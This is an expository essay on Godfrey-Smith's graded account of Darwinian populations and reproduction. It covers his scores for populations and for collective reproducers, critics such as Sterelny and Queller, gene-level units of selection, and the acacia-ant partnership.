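S measures how far differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic differences between the members of a population. Godfrey-Smith defines an object's intrinsic properties as those that do not depend on the existence or arrangement of other objects. A bird's wing shape is intrinsic, unlike its distance from the nearest cat. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Burian 2010), another review of the book, gives an example in which lightning kills one twin before it can reproduce, and the other has many offspring. That difference contributes to a low S, whereas a difference caused by one twin's better resistance to disease would contribute to a high S.

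When S is very low, the result is mostly drift, because success does not indicate which traits are useful. But extrinsic features can be heritable. Possums in a good area have more young, and the young tend to settle near where they were born, so over time more of the population lives there. Godfrey-Smith argues that when extrinsic features largely determine fitness, little can happen beyond this kind of movement. The population ends up in better places, but the animals do not become better adapted.

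In 2007 Godfrey-Smith had separated selection from drift with a yes-or-no test based on whether differences in a trait had helped cause the differences in reproduction. With S, the answer can be a matter of degree. According to Burian, Godfrey-Smith concludes that it is a mistake to treat selection and drift as opposing forces, because the contrast between them consists of differences in scores such as S and C.

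### How to read the diagrams

Godfrey-Smith draws populations as points in a cube whose three dimensions each represent one score. The best-known version uses H, C and S. A population is normally assumed to score high on everything the cube leaves out, so that its position shows the effect of the three plotted scores alone.

Paradigm populations lie near the corner where all three scores are high. Lowering H alone moves a population from that corner towards error catastrophe. A population with a high H but a low C and S undergoes extreme drift, in which offspring resemble their parents but their survival depends on their circumstances. At the opposite corner, where all three scores are near 0, change is unpredictable, and Burian describes such a population as unsustainable. The distance between two points is only suggestive, because the scores have no common unit. Godfrey-Smith uses a second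 cube, with axes for B, G and I, to compare forms of reproduction.

### Scoring the cells of an ant

Sterelny contrasts ants with the cells of a worker ant, which are a clear but minimal Darwinian population. The full comparison might look like this.

| Score | Cells of one worker ant | Ants in a wild population |
|---|---|---|
| H | High: dividing cells copy their genes accurately | Fairly high: offspring resemble their parents, though sex mixes the parents' genes |
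| V | Low: all the cells come from one egg and differ genetically only through new mutations | High: ants differ in many inherited traits |
| α | Low: the body controls when most cells divide | High: ants compete for food and places to nest |
| C | Uneven: many mutations do not affect cell division, but a few disrupt it completely | Fairly high: slightly stronger jaws usually make a slight difference |
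| S | Low: a cell's position largely decides whether its line continues | Fairly high: an ant's own traits affect its chances of founding a colony |

Cells have a low S because, in many animals, a cell's position in the early embryo determines whether its descendants will include eggs or sperm. Two cells may be alike internally, but only one may begin a line that can continue after the body dies. A mutation that makes a gut cell divide faster may spread through the gut, but it does not enter the eggs or sperm. In a sterile worker ant, no line of cells continues into another ant, however well it does within the worker's body.

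This score depends on the time span. A cell's own character can affect how many daughter cells it has over a few days, so the cells still qualify as a minimal population, but position matters far more over many generations of ants. Evolution among the cells therefore has little chance to build anything complex before the worker dies.

The table's S score for ants best fits young queens that are trying to found colonies. In many ant species, a larva's food largely determines whether it becomes a queen or a worker, and most workers never reproduce. Food is an extrinsic cause, so counting the workers lowers S for the ants too. In his reply to Sterelny, Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether the relevant Darwinian individuals are the ants, their colonies or both.

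### The dispute over S

Sterelny accepts that H, V and C are important but resists S. He first questions whether "intrinsic" has a clear meaning. A rat's taste in food depends on its mother and its early experience as well as its genes, so he asks whether the preference is intrinsic. Godfrey-Smith answers that it is, because the preference, once formed, is a feature of the rat, even though outside influences helped to produce it and may affect how heritable it is.

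Courtship displays are harder for him, as he admits. Great crested grebes perform long sequences of movements in pairs. Sterelny suggests that neither bird may have the whole routine in its head, and that each responds to its partner's last move. A male could then complete his part only if the female made the right moves, so the ability to perform it would not be intrinsic to him.

Godfrey-Smith accepts this description and concludes that biologists should think differently about the trait. Each bird has a set of responses, and selection shaped one set in males and another in females. The display appears when the two interact. He therefore distinguishes a direct origin explanation, in which a new kind of individual arises through change in one population, from a co-evolutionary one, in which separately evolved things combine to produce something new, and the display has the second kind. This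 answer protects S, but only by denying that the male's half of the display is a trait of the male.

Beaver dams raise a further difficulty. Living behind a deep, secure dam is not an intrinsic property of a beaver, because it depends on the dam. Yet early beavers with better dams presumably survived and reproduced more than others, and selection gradually produced the elaborate dams that beavers build today. The same is true of termites, whose fitness depends on their mounds and on their relations with other termites. Sterelny concludes that selection can build complex adaptations out of extrinsic differences, provided that the animals actively create and maintain those differences, which excludes accidents such as being near a lightning strike.

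Godfrey-Smith's symposium reply does not address the dams. He could extend his answer about the rats and say that the tendency to build a good dam is intrinsic, even though living behind one is not. Sterelny's example of the gerygone, a small Australian bird, shows the limits of that defence. The bird may start by choosing only a site and materials, after which the growing nest prompts each further step. If so, its ability to build the complete nest depends partly on the nest, as the male grebe's ability to complete his display depends on the female.

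Sterelny proposes applying the distinction to the causes of heredity instead of to traits. He asks whether offspring resemble their parents because of something internal to them or because outside conditions happen to recur. This gives the same result as S for possums that inherit a good location and for body cells whose daughters remain in the same tissue. In both cases the resemblance comes from where the offspring are, and little adaptation follows. It gives a better result for beavers, whose dams resemble their parents' dams largely because of tendencies that beavers inherit. Sterelny's version therefore seems to keep what is useful in S, though the score would then measure what causes heredity rather than what causes differences in reproduction.

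## Scoring reproduction: bottlenecks, specialised reproductive parts and integration

Biologists can assign the population scores only if they can tell which things belong to a population and which are their offspring. To measure competition for reproduction in a grove of aspens, they must first decide whether the grove contains one aspen or a thousand. O'Connor gives this as one reason Godfrey-Smith needs a second set of scores, for reproduction itself.

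Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, describes reproduction as one or more parents making a new individual of broadly the same kind. This description works well for people and fruit flies, but in many plants and colonies it is unclear whether anything new has appeared, or whether the new thing is an individual.

### Growth or reproduction?

Hundreds or thousands of apparently separate quaking aspens, spread over many acres, may all have grown from a single root system that they still share. Botanists call each apparent tree a ramet and the whole set a genet, or genetic individual. Some biologists argue that only genets count as individuals in evolution, so a new ramet is growth, not reproduction.

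Godfrey-Smith gives the reasoning for this view. An oak's trunk joins its branches above ground, while an aspen's roots join its stems below ground. This difference hardly seems to affect how many individuals there are. Violets spread by runners, slender stems that produce new plants with their own roots. A runner breaks easily, but the new plant grows from the old one much as a new aspen stem does. The biologist Daniel Janzen extended the argument to dandelions, which can make seeds without sex. He held that all the dandelions descended in this way from one fertilized egg form a single scattered individual, in effect a very large tree without a trunk.

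If a new individual must be genetically new, however, bacteria do not reproduce when they divide without mutating. Suppose a dish contains two strains, and one increases because it tolerates a toxin that harms the other. This is a clear case of natural selection, but on Janzen's view the bacteria would only be growing.

The view also assumes that all parts of a genet are genetically identical, which is only approximately true. A human cell contains about 6 billion DNA bases, and each division miscopies roughly 3 in every 10 billion, so Godfrey-Smith estimates an average of about 1.8 mutations per division. If two cells in the same body are each 40 divisions away from their last common ancestor, 80 divisions separate them, and they should differ by about 80 × 1.8 = 144 mutations. Most of these are in DNA that does not code for proteins. The estimate covers only changes to single bases and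 assumes that mutations do not affect how well cells survive or divide.

In an old oak, too, two branches may have been accumulating different mutations for hundreds of years, and each produces its own pollen and ovules. Genetic sameness is therefore itself a matter of degree, so it cannot sharply separate growth from reproduction.

Godfrey-Smith prefers a permissive answer. If a strawberry's ramets vary, pass on their distinctive traits and differ in how many further ramets they produce, the process meets the conditions for natural selection, even if someone still wants to call it growth.

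### Reproduction of a whole or of its parts

Godfrey-Smith asks what justifies treating a human birth differently from the splitting of a buffalo herd. When a herd grows and splits in two, we may be inclined to say that only the buffalo have reproduced. A human being is also a collection, made of cells, but few people would say that a birth is only the reproduction of cells that happen to end up in a certain arrangement.

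Some organisms are intermediate cases. Slime mould amoebae live separately in the soil while food is plentiful. When food runs short, up to hundreds of thousands of them gather into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and becomes a stalk that scatters some of the cells as spores. A colony of *Volvox*, a green alga, grows from a single founding cell rather than many. The founder divides repeatedly and its descendants stay attached, with some specialized for swimming and others for reproduction.

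Pinot meunier, a traditional champagne grape, raises both problems. Growers have propagated it from cuttings for hundreds of years, so each vine could count either as a new plant or as a detached piece of an old one. A grape shoot grows from a tip with three layers of cells, and each layer produces more cells of its own kind. Pinot meunier has a mutation in one layer that makes it smaller than its close relative Pinot noir, with different leaves and earlier fruit. The vine cannot pass on this mutation through its seeds, because pollen and ovules come from another layer, but a cutting contains all three layers and so preserves the mixture.

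As a result, a cell in the mutant layer of a French vine is more closely related to cells in the same layer of a vine in New Zealand than to the cells beside it in a different layer. Botanists call the plant a chimera, which strictly means a body that began as a mixture of cells from different lines. The name fits if taking a cutting counts as reproduction, so that each cutting is a new individual. If it counts as growth, and all the vines are parts of one huge plant, the better word is "mosaic", a body that started out uniform and diverged through mutation.

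### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

Godfrey-Smith sorts these cases into three kinds of reproducer instead of using one definition. He calls a bacterium a simple reproducer because it contains the machinery that reproduces it. A collective reproducer has parts that can themselves reproduce, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* explains that those parts must do so largely through their own resources. Humans, oaks and buffalo herds are collective reproducers. Viruses and genes are scaffolded reproducers, which depend on machinery outside themselves. A virus multiplies only by getting a cell to copy its genetic material and make its protein coat.

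These categories shade into one another. Animal and plant cells contain mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria. Mitochondria still multiply and die on a partly independent schedule, so each cell is a simple reproducer with some features of a collective one.

Godfrey-Smith proposes three scores, B, G and I, for collective reproducers only. A gene does not score low for lacking a bottleneck or a germ line, because neither helps explain how genes reproduce. The scores also do not cover partnerships such as an acacia tree and the ants that guard it, since the tree and the ants reproduce separately.

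### How bottlenecks work

B measures how far a life cycle narrows between one generation and the next. A human life begins with a single cell, so its B is as high as possible. An aspen ramet starts from more than one cell but far fewer than it will eventually contain, so its B is intermediate.

A narrow bottleneck makes the cells of each new body nearly uniform and moves variation from within bodies to between them. Suppose a fraction *p* of a parent's cells carry a mutation and each offspring grows from *n* of those cells, picked at random. If every founding cell contributes equally to the body, the expected variances are

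between offspring: *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

within offspring: *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 1/*n*)

With one founding cell, all the variation is between offspring, because each body has the mutation in every cell or in none. With two founding cells, half the variation is between offspring. With a hundred, only 1% is, so selection among bodies has very little variation to act on, while selection among the cells inside each body has plenty.

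A bottleneck also allows a single mutation to have a larger effect. Because development starts again from one cell, a mutation in that cell can alter early steps on which many later ones depend, and so reshape the whole organism. A mutation in the growing tip of an oak branch affects only what grows from that tip, unless it is passed on through an acorn.

Narrowing alone is not enough for reproduction. Many animals lose most of their cells during metamorphosis, but one old body gives rise to only one new body. If no individual can leave more than one successor, individuals can differ in reproductive success only when some leave none, which shrinks the population. Godfrey-Smith therefore distinguishes reproduction that can multiply individuals from replacement.

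### How a germ line and integration work

G measures reproductive specialization, the degree to which only some parts of a collective can found new collectives. In mammals, the cells that will produce eggs and sperm separate from the rest early in life and form the germ line. The remaining cells, called somatic cells, can divide but cannot naturally give rise to a new animal, so their lineages end when the body dies.

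The same score, G, applies to insect colonies. In a honeybee colony, the queen and the male drones reproduce and the female workers do not. Many other bees have no such division of labour, which makes it harder to regard their groups as reproducing units. Oaks have an intermediate G, because they reproduce on every branch and cells all over the tree can contribute to an acorn.

I stands for overall integration, which covers division of labour, the dependence of parts on one another and the boundary between the collective and its surroundings. A buffalo can survive after leaving its herd, but a human heart cell cannot survive for long without lungs and blood vessels. Parts that depend on each other this much tend to live or die together, and their success depends largely on the success of the whole.

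Integration and reproductive specialization (G) often occur together, but Godfrey-Smith treats them as separate because one can be high when the other is low. An oak is more integrated than a *Volvox* colony, but *Volvox* separates its reproductive cells more completely. Reproductive specialization is also related to bottlenecks (B) in practice. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (2024) compares many groups of organisms and finds that those with strict one-cell bottlenecks tend to set aside a germ line early.

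### Placing organisms in the space

Godfrey-Smith draws B, G and I as the three dimensions of a cube and scores each example 0, 0.5 or 1 on each dimension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Long descriptions for some figures in Biological Individuals* lists the positions from his 2009 book. The last column here gives a rough reason for each.

| Collective | B | G | I | Why it belongs there |
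|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo herd | 0 | 0 | 0 | It splits into large groups of animals that can all live and breed elsewhere |
| Sponge | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A piece with many cells can become a new sponge, though the cells do work together |
| Slime mould | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Many amoebae gather to form it, and only some become spores |
| Aspen ramet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | It grows from a narrow part of the root system into a complete tree |
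| *Gonium* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | This small relative of *Volvox* starts from one cell, but all its cells can reproduce |
| Oak from an acorn | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | It starts from one cell, but every branch can make acorns |
| *Volvox carteri* | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | It starts from one cell and has specialized reproductive cells, but is only loosely organized |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 | It has a one-cell start, a separate germ line and a highly integrated body |

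The scores describe a way of reproducing, not a species. The entry for aspens applies to ramets that grow from roots. An aspen that grows from a seed begins as one cell, so it should share the oak's position. Sponges can also develop from eggs, so a score of 0 for B suits only those that grow from fragments.

Three values per score are enough to separate a herd from a human, but they hide differences that matter to selection. Two founding cells divide the variation very differently from a hundred, yet both cases could have a B of 0.5. To predict how a particular plant would evolve, a biologist would need to know the number of founding cells and how related they are. The table is better suited to showing why a herd and a human should be judged differently. Godfrey-Smith can accept that a herd reproduces to a slight degree when it splits, without treating it as the equal of a human or an oak.

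### What happens to the parts

As a collective gains these features, its parts usually become worse examples of Darwinian individuals, the members of a population that can change by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith calls this de-Darwinization. It explains why the cells of a worker ant score low as a population even though their distant ancestors competed as free-living cells.

The collective's bottleneck lowers V (variation) among its members, its germ line lowers S (dependence on intrinsic differences) and its integration lowers α (reproductive competition). Dennett, a philosopher who reviewed the book in the symposium, points out that cancer restores this competition.

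The loss is only partial, because body cells remain Darwinian individuals, though only in a minimal population. Mitochondria have lost more in some respects. They have lost most of their genes to the cell nucleus and can no longer live alone, but they still reproduce inside the cell. Slime-mould amoebae have lost much less. They spend part of their lives as independent cells, and because many of them join to form each slug, the slug may contain several competing types. A type that is unusually good at becoming spores could spread even if it made the stalk worse at scattering them.

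De-Darwinization also connects the scores to the history of life. Okasha notes in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* that biologists believe many-celled life evolved from single cells at least sixteen times. The first many-celled organisms were probably loose clusters that formed when dividing cells failed to separate. Many of these lineages never became complex, such as the thin filaments Godfrey-Smith mentions, which still live in the sea. In others, selection among clusters eventually produced bodies with a germ line and close cooperation between cells.

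Hull's account of an interactor requires something that already acts as a cohesive whole. Okasha argues that requiring cohesion at the start excludes the cases evolutionary theory has to explain, in which early clusters had little cohesion and their descendants acquired it. Graded scores avoid this problem because an early cluster can count as a poor collective reproducer and its descendants as better ones.

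Okasha describes the change slightly differently, saying that the cells stopped being organisms when the larger body became one. He reserves "organism" for the highest level of a living thing that has adaptations and works as a functional unit. This is compatible with Godfrey-Smith's view that the cells are still Darwinian individuals, since a thing can take part in natural selection without being an organism.

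### Reproduction without shared matter

When a bacterium divides, each daughter contains some of its parent's material. Some scaffolded reproducers pass on only their structure, which Godfrey-Smith calls formal reproduction. A retrovirus such as HIV, for example, carries its genes as RNA. The infected cell contains a DNA copy of those genes and uses it to make new viral RNA and proteins. The new virus closely resembles the old one but contains none of the same matter, except by accident.

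Prions are a more doubtful case. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins with the same chemical sequence misfold in the same way, causing diseases such as mad cow disease. The first protein passes on only its shape. It does not create the second protein or determine its sequence. One could call the second protein the first one's offspring or an old protein that has changed, so the line between reproduction and transformation is blurred here, as the line between reproduction and growth is in the aspen.

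Some stretches of DNA can reproduce in both ways. In ordinary copying, the two strands of a DNA molecule separate and each becomes half of a new molecule, so both offspring inherit some of the parent's matter. A LINE transposon, a kind of "jumping gene", can also reproduce through RNA. The cell makes an RNA copy of it and uses that copy to build proteins, which carry the RNA back to the nucleus and write its sequence into another place in the chromosomes. The original DNA stays where it was and contributes no material to the new copy.

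These cases count against the philosopher James Griesemer's theory of reproduction. He defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is the piece from which an offspring grows, such as a seed or an egg. Material overlap means that the offspring is made from parts of its parents, and developmental capacity means that it can change over its life until it is able to reproduce. Griesemer thinks the replicator theory of Dawkins and Hull is wrong to treat offspring merely as similar copies, because biology is about physical things that come from other physical things.

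Godfrey-Smith agrees that material overlap is important in most reproduction, but denies that natural selection requires it. He counts retroviruses among the paradigm cases because they vary, pass on small differences reliably and evolve quickly. He accepts that an unbroken chain of physical causes links each virus to its offspring, as a defender of Griesemer might point out, but causing something is different from supplying the matter it is made of. He also thinks it a stretch to say that viruses "develop". His strongest concession to Griesemer is that formal reproduction depends on other things that reproduce materially, since a retrovirus needs living cells. That supports material overlap as a condition for life as we know it, but not for every population that evolves.

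In a thought experiment by Dennett, Herb and Alice have their genomes sequenced, and a computer mixes the two sequences as egg and sperm production would. A laboratory then builds the resulting DNA from scratch and puts it into a human egg, which becomes a baby named Hal. Godfrey-Smith agreed that Hal is the offspring of Herb and Alice, even if none of their matter went into him. Dennett concluded that reproduction is fundamentally the transmission of information. Godfrey-Smith replied that the computer processes information, but that ordinary inheritance requires only that a similar structure be re-created in the next generation.

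Soon after this exchange, the biologist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a manufactured genome. Godfrey-Smith remarked that it had a formal parent, which supplied the sequence, and a material parent, which supplied the cell. By contrast, *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* opens with an argument that a synthetic genome does not belong to the lineage of the genome on which biologists modelled it. If so, a sequence can reappear in a new organism without descending from the original, and biologists who infer descent from sequences alone would sometimes mistake the source of a sequence for an ancestor.

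## Genes as candidate units: what is there to count?

A virus particle and a gene both need outside machinery to reproduce. A virus particle has a definite edge, but it is often unclear where a gene begins and ends. If we have to decide what counts as one gene before scoring genes, that decision might determine the scores.

Godfrey-Smith concluded that genes are mostly marginal Darwinian individuals, but the evolutionary biologist David Queller used the same scheme to argue that they are good ones.

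### Too many ways to count

The case for treating genes as units of selection starts from sexual reproduction. When an animal makes sperm or eggs, the matching chromosomes from its mother and father swap pieces in a process called crossing-over. Dawkins, in *Foxes in the Show*, quotes the biologist George Williams's conclusion that Socrates' genes may still be with us but his genotype is not. Because only fragments of a genotype last, Williams and Dawkins looked for the unit of selection among them. They counted a stretch of DNA as a gene if it was under a selection pressure "several or many times" the rate at which mutation and crossing-over change it.

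Godfrey-Smith objects that under this definition there is no definite number of human genes, although there is a definite number of chromosomes and of nucleotides, the single letters of DNA. Suppose mutation and crossing-over together change DNA at a rate of 2 in 100 million per letter per generation, roughly the human rate, and a variant gives its carriers a 1% advantage. If "many" means fifty times, every stretch of up to 10,000 letters that contains the variant is a gene, and there are about 50 million such overlapping stretches. If "several" means five times, the limit is 100,000 letters, and there are about 5 billion. If a change in climate then cuts the advantage to 0.1%, both limits shrink tenfold and most of these stretches stop counting as genes, although the DNA has not changed.

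Defining a gene as a stretch that codes for a protein does not solve the problem, because crossing-over can cut through the middle of such a stretch. Godfrey-Smith therefore rejects Dawkins's remark that genes have a "flintlike integrity" in *Philosophy of Biology*. The geneticist R. A. Fisher argued in 1930 that sustained evolution requires inheritance by discrete particles. Godfrey-Smith agrees that inheritance turned out to involve particles, but says that they are the nucleotides and that nothing larger fits Fisher's description.

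Sterelny points out a dilemma in the argument. Bacterial genes have fairly clear boundaries, but a bacterium usually passes on its whole genome, so its genes succeed or fail together. In plants and animals, sex allows genes to succeed or fail separately but makes their boundaries less clear.

Godfrey-Smith also doubts that biologists who speak of selection on genes are counting genes. To measure the success of a gene for long necks, they count the giraffes that carry it. A longer neck has more cells and so more copies of the gene, but nobody treats those extra copies as extra fitness. He concludes that much talk about genes is really about organisms and their genetic features. Queller replies that one could equally say much talk about organisms is really about genes.

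### Queller's one-site populations

Queller, in *A gene's eye view of Darwinian populations*, his contribution to the symposium by Dennett and colleagues, agrees with Godfrey-Smith that selection does not require exact copying. He finds that genes nonetheless do well on all five population scores. DNA copies resemble their originals far more closely than offspring organisms resemble their parents, so H is very high. Genes vary, which satisfies V, and they compete with one another to reproduce, which satisfies α. Queller expects C to be about as high for genes as for organisms, because an organism's fitness landscape derives from its genes. He gives genes a good S because gene variants cause the effects on which selection acts.

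To solve the counting problem, Queller treats all the copies of a variant in one body as a single unit when the body's cells are clones. A herd of 1,000 deer, each with two sets of chromosomes, then has 2,000 genes at any one site. He also treats each site as having its own population, because variants at a site compete only with other variants at that site. The rest of the genome is part of their environment, and a jumping gene that copies itself to a new site has migrated to another population. Burian observes that Godfrey-Smith himself treats populations as conceptually prior to their members. Queller follows the same order, using competition to identify the populations before he decides what their members are.

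For Queller, those members are the smallest differences on which selection could act. The difference is usually a single nucleotide, though it may be a longer insertion or deletion. These units have clear boundaries and do not overlap. A site where every animal has the same nucleotide is hardly a Darwinian population, since V is 0, but it can become a good one as soon as a mutation occurs. Queller finds this consequence strange but not illogical.

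Queller recognizes that a useful nucleotide may die out because it lies close to a harmful one and parents pass the two on together. In a strictly asexual species, all sites are inherited together, so a single site with a large effect can determine for a time whether the others spread or die out. Queller compares the unlucky nucleotide to an animal born in a poor habitat, where the local population contributes almost nothing to the species' future. The animal is still a Darwinian individual, and may even be fitter than luckier animals elsewhere. The comparison is apt, but it does not raise the nucleotide's score on S, which is lower when success depends on location.

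Queller also defends genes against the charge that relying on outside machinery makes them less Darwinian. Cowbirds leave other species to raise their young, and males depend heavily on machinery in the egg, yet nobody doubts that both are Darwinian individuals. Godfrey-Smith replies that he never made this charge, since he counts HIV as a paradigm case, and the two disagree instead about the size of the unit.

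### What selection can do with four letters

DNA has four nucleotides, A, C, G and T, so a population at a single site can have only four kinds of member. Godfrey-Smith calls this "Darwinian atomism". The proportions of the four can rise and fall, and mutation can turn one into another, but no other change is possible. By contrast, a stretch of ten nucleotides has over a million possible sequences, and a stretch of 900, enough to code for a modest protein, has more than 10⁵⁴¹.

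Once all four nucleotides are present at a site, selection there can explain why some are common and others rare, but it can no longer help explain the origin of anything new. New proteins still evolve, but on Queller's view each is the joint product of many populations, one for each site. Godfrey-Smith explained the grebes' courtship display as a product of co-evolution in this way, but Queller's view would require the same kind of explanation for almost every new trait, even the ability to make a single protein. Godfrey-Smith does not regard this as a refutation, because biologists can still explain eyes and immune systems directly as changes in populations of organisms, and Queller does not ask them to give up such explanations.

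The effect on the scores is more damaging. Continuity (C) concerns the effects of small changes, but a nucleotide can't change by a small amount because there is nothing between adenine and thymine. Nucleotides can only be compared chemically, with adenine similar to guanine and cytosine similar to thymine. If swapping two similar nucleotides usually affects the organism less than swapping two dissimilar ones, the population has slight continuity.

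S falls because most of what happens to a nucleotide depends on things outside it, including the nucleotides next door. Suppose the copies at a site leave one descendant copy each on average, with a variance of 1, and having G instead of A raises that average by 1%. If half the copies are G, the difference between G and A accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01² = 0.000025 of the variance, or one part in 40,000. You could therefore infer almost nothing from the success of any one copy about whether it is a G or an A. Selection can still spread G through a large population despite the low S, because accidents average out. The 1% is also an average, taken over different partners on the matching chromosome.

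Longer stretches of DNA have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

| | Single nucleotide | Longer stretch, such as one that codes for a protein |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Sharp | Blurred by crossing-over |
| Count | Two per animal at each site | Many rival counts |
| Possible variants | Four | Vastly many |
| C | Barely applies | Fairly high |
| S | Low | Higher |
| Origin of new variants | Selection within one population explains almost none | Selection within one population can help to explain them |

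Godfrey-Smith thinks that defenders of the gene's-eye view would do better with the longer stretches, even though he considers them "very dubious entities".

Queller, in *The gene's eye view, the Gouldian knot, Fisherian swords*, a later paper, still allows the gene to be as small as one nucleotide and argues that it is a genuine cause of selection. Critics had complained that genes interact in such complicated ways that nobody can isolate the effect of one. Queller replies that only two kinds of other gene matter to selection on a given gene. Co-replicators tend to occur together with it, and co-interactors change the effect it has. Let *s*₁ be the effect of the variant in question on its own fitness, *s*₂ the effect of a variant at another site, and *s*₁₂ the extra effect when both are present. The variant spreads if this sum is positive:

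*s*₁ + *b* *s*₂ + *c* *s*₁₂

Here *b* measures how strongly the two variants tend to occur together, and *c* how strongly having the first goes with having both.

Suppose the variants occur independently, so that *b* is 0 and *c* is the frequency of the second variant. The first variant lowers fitness by 1%, but the combination adds 3%. If half the population has the second variant, the sum is −1% + 0.5 × 3% = +0.5%, and the first variant spreads. If a fifth has it, the sum is −0.4%, and the first variant declines.

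This answers the complaint about complexity well, because genes that are neither co-replicators nor co-interactors can be left out of the calculation. But it does not raise S, because whether a nucleotide spreads or declines can depend on what is common at another site. Queller accepts that the causal unit is now "dispersed" and more abstract than a piece of chromosome, so his account loses some of the simplicity that made single nucleotides attractive as units.

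### Selfish genetic elements

Some genes spread without benefiting the organism and may even harm it. A segregation distorter, like those in Lewontin's house mice, disables sperm or eggs that carry the rival variant. Godfrey-Smith, like almost everyone else, accepts that selection acts on these genes as Darwinian individuals.

Queller sees a double standard in letting selfish genes qualify but not other genes. Selfish genes depend on the cell's machinery as much as other genes do, their boundaries are no clearer, and jumping genes are even harder to count. The only relevant difference he finds is that nobody can explain the spread of selfish genes by looking at organisms alone. That is a fact about the organism-level description, and he concludes that if selfish genes qualify, other genes should too.

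Godfrey-Smith admits in his reply to Queller that this is a problem. He says that each candidate should be scored on its own features, not on whether it offers the best available description, because a gene does not become a better Darwinian individual when the alternatives are especially bad. This principle applies to any candidate unit, and it is stricter than the standard biologists usually follow when choosing between models.

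Godfrey-Smith then tries to meet the objection by that standard. Many distorters, including those in mice, are large blocks of DNA inside an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has flipped end to end. The inversion protects the block from crossing-over, so its edges are more definite than an ordinary gene's. LINE transposons also have clearer boundaries than most genes, because they travel as units. He claims only that this answer works in some cases, and Queller's objection still applies to selfish genes that lack such integrity.

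A further defence could appeal to S. Suppose a male has one copy of a distorter, which gets into 90% of his surviving sperm. The distorter and its rival share a body, and therefore most of its good and bad luck, so the distorter's advantage is largely due to what it does. An ordinary nucleotide with a 1% advantage has far less influence over its own success. The distorter's advantage is not wholly intrinsic, because it needs a vulnerable rival. But this defence relies on the distorter's own features, as the principle requires, and would work even if the distorter's edges were blurred.

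Godfrey-Smith later described selfish genes as derivative cases, no more a model for genes in general than parasitism is for life in general. That does not answer the charge of a double standard, since a parasite can be as good a Darwinian individual as its host. Queller similarly argues that if selection "sees" only organisms, as some critics say, then even selfish genes could not cause evolution, yet those critics accept that they do.

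### How far the choice of unit fixes the score

The trade-off in the table is a fact about genomes that arises because crossing-over can cut a chromosome almost anywhere. In humans, it makes roughly one cut per 100 million letters each generation. A stretch of 1,000 letters therefore stays intact about 99,999 times in 100,000, a stretch of 10,000 letters about 9,999 times in 10,000, and a stretch of 100 million letters a little over a third of the time. The chance of staying intact declines smoothly with length, so there is no particular length at which a gene naturally ends.

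Without crossing-over, the trade-off disappears. A bacterium that exchanges no DNA passes on its whole genome, which has definite edges and an enormous number of possible variants. An inversion has a similar effect on one part of a chromosome. These differences do not depend on who is counting or why.

Whether "genes" are paradigm Darwinian individuals has no answer until the analyst chooses which fragments to call genes. After that, the scores depend on the biology. A population of single nucleotides has a low S even if the person scoring it favours the gene's-eye view. This leaves less to choice than conventionalism does. Conventionalists say that gene-level and organism-level models describe one process equally well, whereas Queller and Godfrey-Smith are scoring different collections of objects, and each could be right about his own.

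The dispute also shows that Godfrey-Smith's scheme gives no way to tell which of millions of overlapping stretches of DNA is the best candidate. An aspen grove can also be counted in rival ways, but there he can grade the candidates by their bottlenecks, reproductive specialization and integration. He has no equivalent criteria for stretches of DNA. He could add the chance that a stretch escapes crossing-over, but used alone this criterion would always favour the shortest stretch.

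Godfrey-Smith considers a more conciliatory view, on which the boundaries of genes are unclear only at close range. Economists can count people without deciding whether gut bacteria are part of a person, and perhaps a biologist who studies a whole species over a long period can count genes in the same way. Godfrey-Smith is more sympathetic to the opposite view, that genomes are organized at every scale and that dividing them into competing genes is always a deliberate simplification. If that view is right, comparing genes' scores with organisms' scores means comparing parts of a simplified model with actual living things.

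## Adapted units that do not reproduce

Genes are copied even when the boundaries between them are unclear. Some partnerships between species, by contrast, form wholes that are well adapted and easy to identify but have no offspring. If a unit of selection must reproduce, such a whole doesn't qualify, however much selection has shaped it.

### Ants that guard their tree

Bullhorn acacias grow hollow structures in which ants nest, and some also feed the ants. The ants patrol the tree and protect it from herbivores. This work benefits the ants only because it benefits the tree they live in. In the symposium by Dennett and colleagues, Sterelny argues that this combination of tree and ants is the product of powerful selection but fits badly into Godfrey-Smith's scheme.

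An acacia and its ants, taken as a pair, have no clear line of descent. Acacias and ant colonies each reproduce, but a young tree has ants from its parent tree's colony only by accident. One colony may drive out another, and colonies of different species sometimes share a tree. At most, one could call a pair the offspring of another pair if either its tree or its ants descend from that pair. A pair could then have one parent through its tree and an unrelated one through its ants, and it would gain a new parent whenever another colony took over.

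Sterelny sees two ways to apply the scheme and finds a problem with each. A biologist can score the acacias and the ants separately, and both will score high, but this records the ants' behaviour without the effect on the tree that made it worthwhile. Scoring the pairs includes that effect, but then a product of strong selection counts as a marginal case. He finds the same dilemma in parasitic barnacles that feminize male crabs, which then care for the barnacles' eggs. Sterelny thinks Dawkins's concept of a "vehicle" describes such cases better, because a vehicle does not have to reproduce.

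Godfrey-Smith adds the example of the bobtail squid, which uses luminous bacteria called vibrios to produce light. A young squid picks up its bacteria from the seawater. The colony usually starts from six to twelve cells, one or two for each of six pockets in the developing light organ. This is a narrow bottleneck, but it doesn't help squid-and-vibrio pairs pass on their differences, because the founding cells need not come from the parent squid.

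### Direct and co-evolutionary explanations

Godfrey-Smith chooses to score the partners separately. He explains the origin of the adapted whole using the distinction he applied to the grebes' courtship display, between direct explanations, which involve a single population, and co-evolutionary ones. The partnership has a co-evolutionary explanation because ants and acacias changed separately, each as part of the other's environment. Selection among ants and selection among acacias can therefore explain the partnership without selection among reproducing pairs.

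Sometimes a new combination of traits becomes likely without any new traits, because existing ones become more common. Suppose one acacia in ten has hollow thorns, one ant colony in ten guards its home, and trees and colonies meet at random. Then one tree in a hundred will have both hollow thorns and guards. If selection raises each proportion to nine in ten, 81 trees in a hundred will have both.

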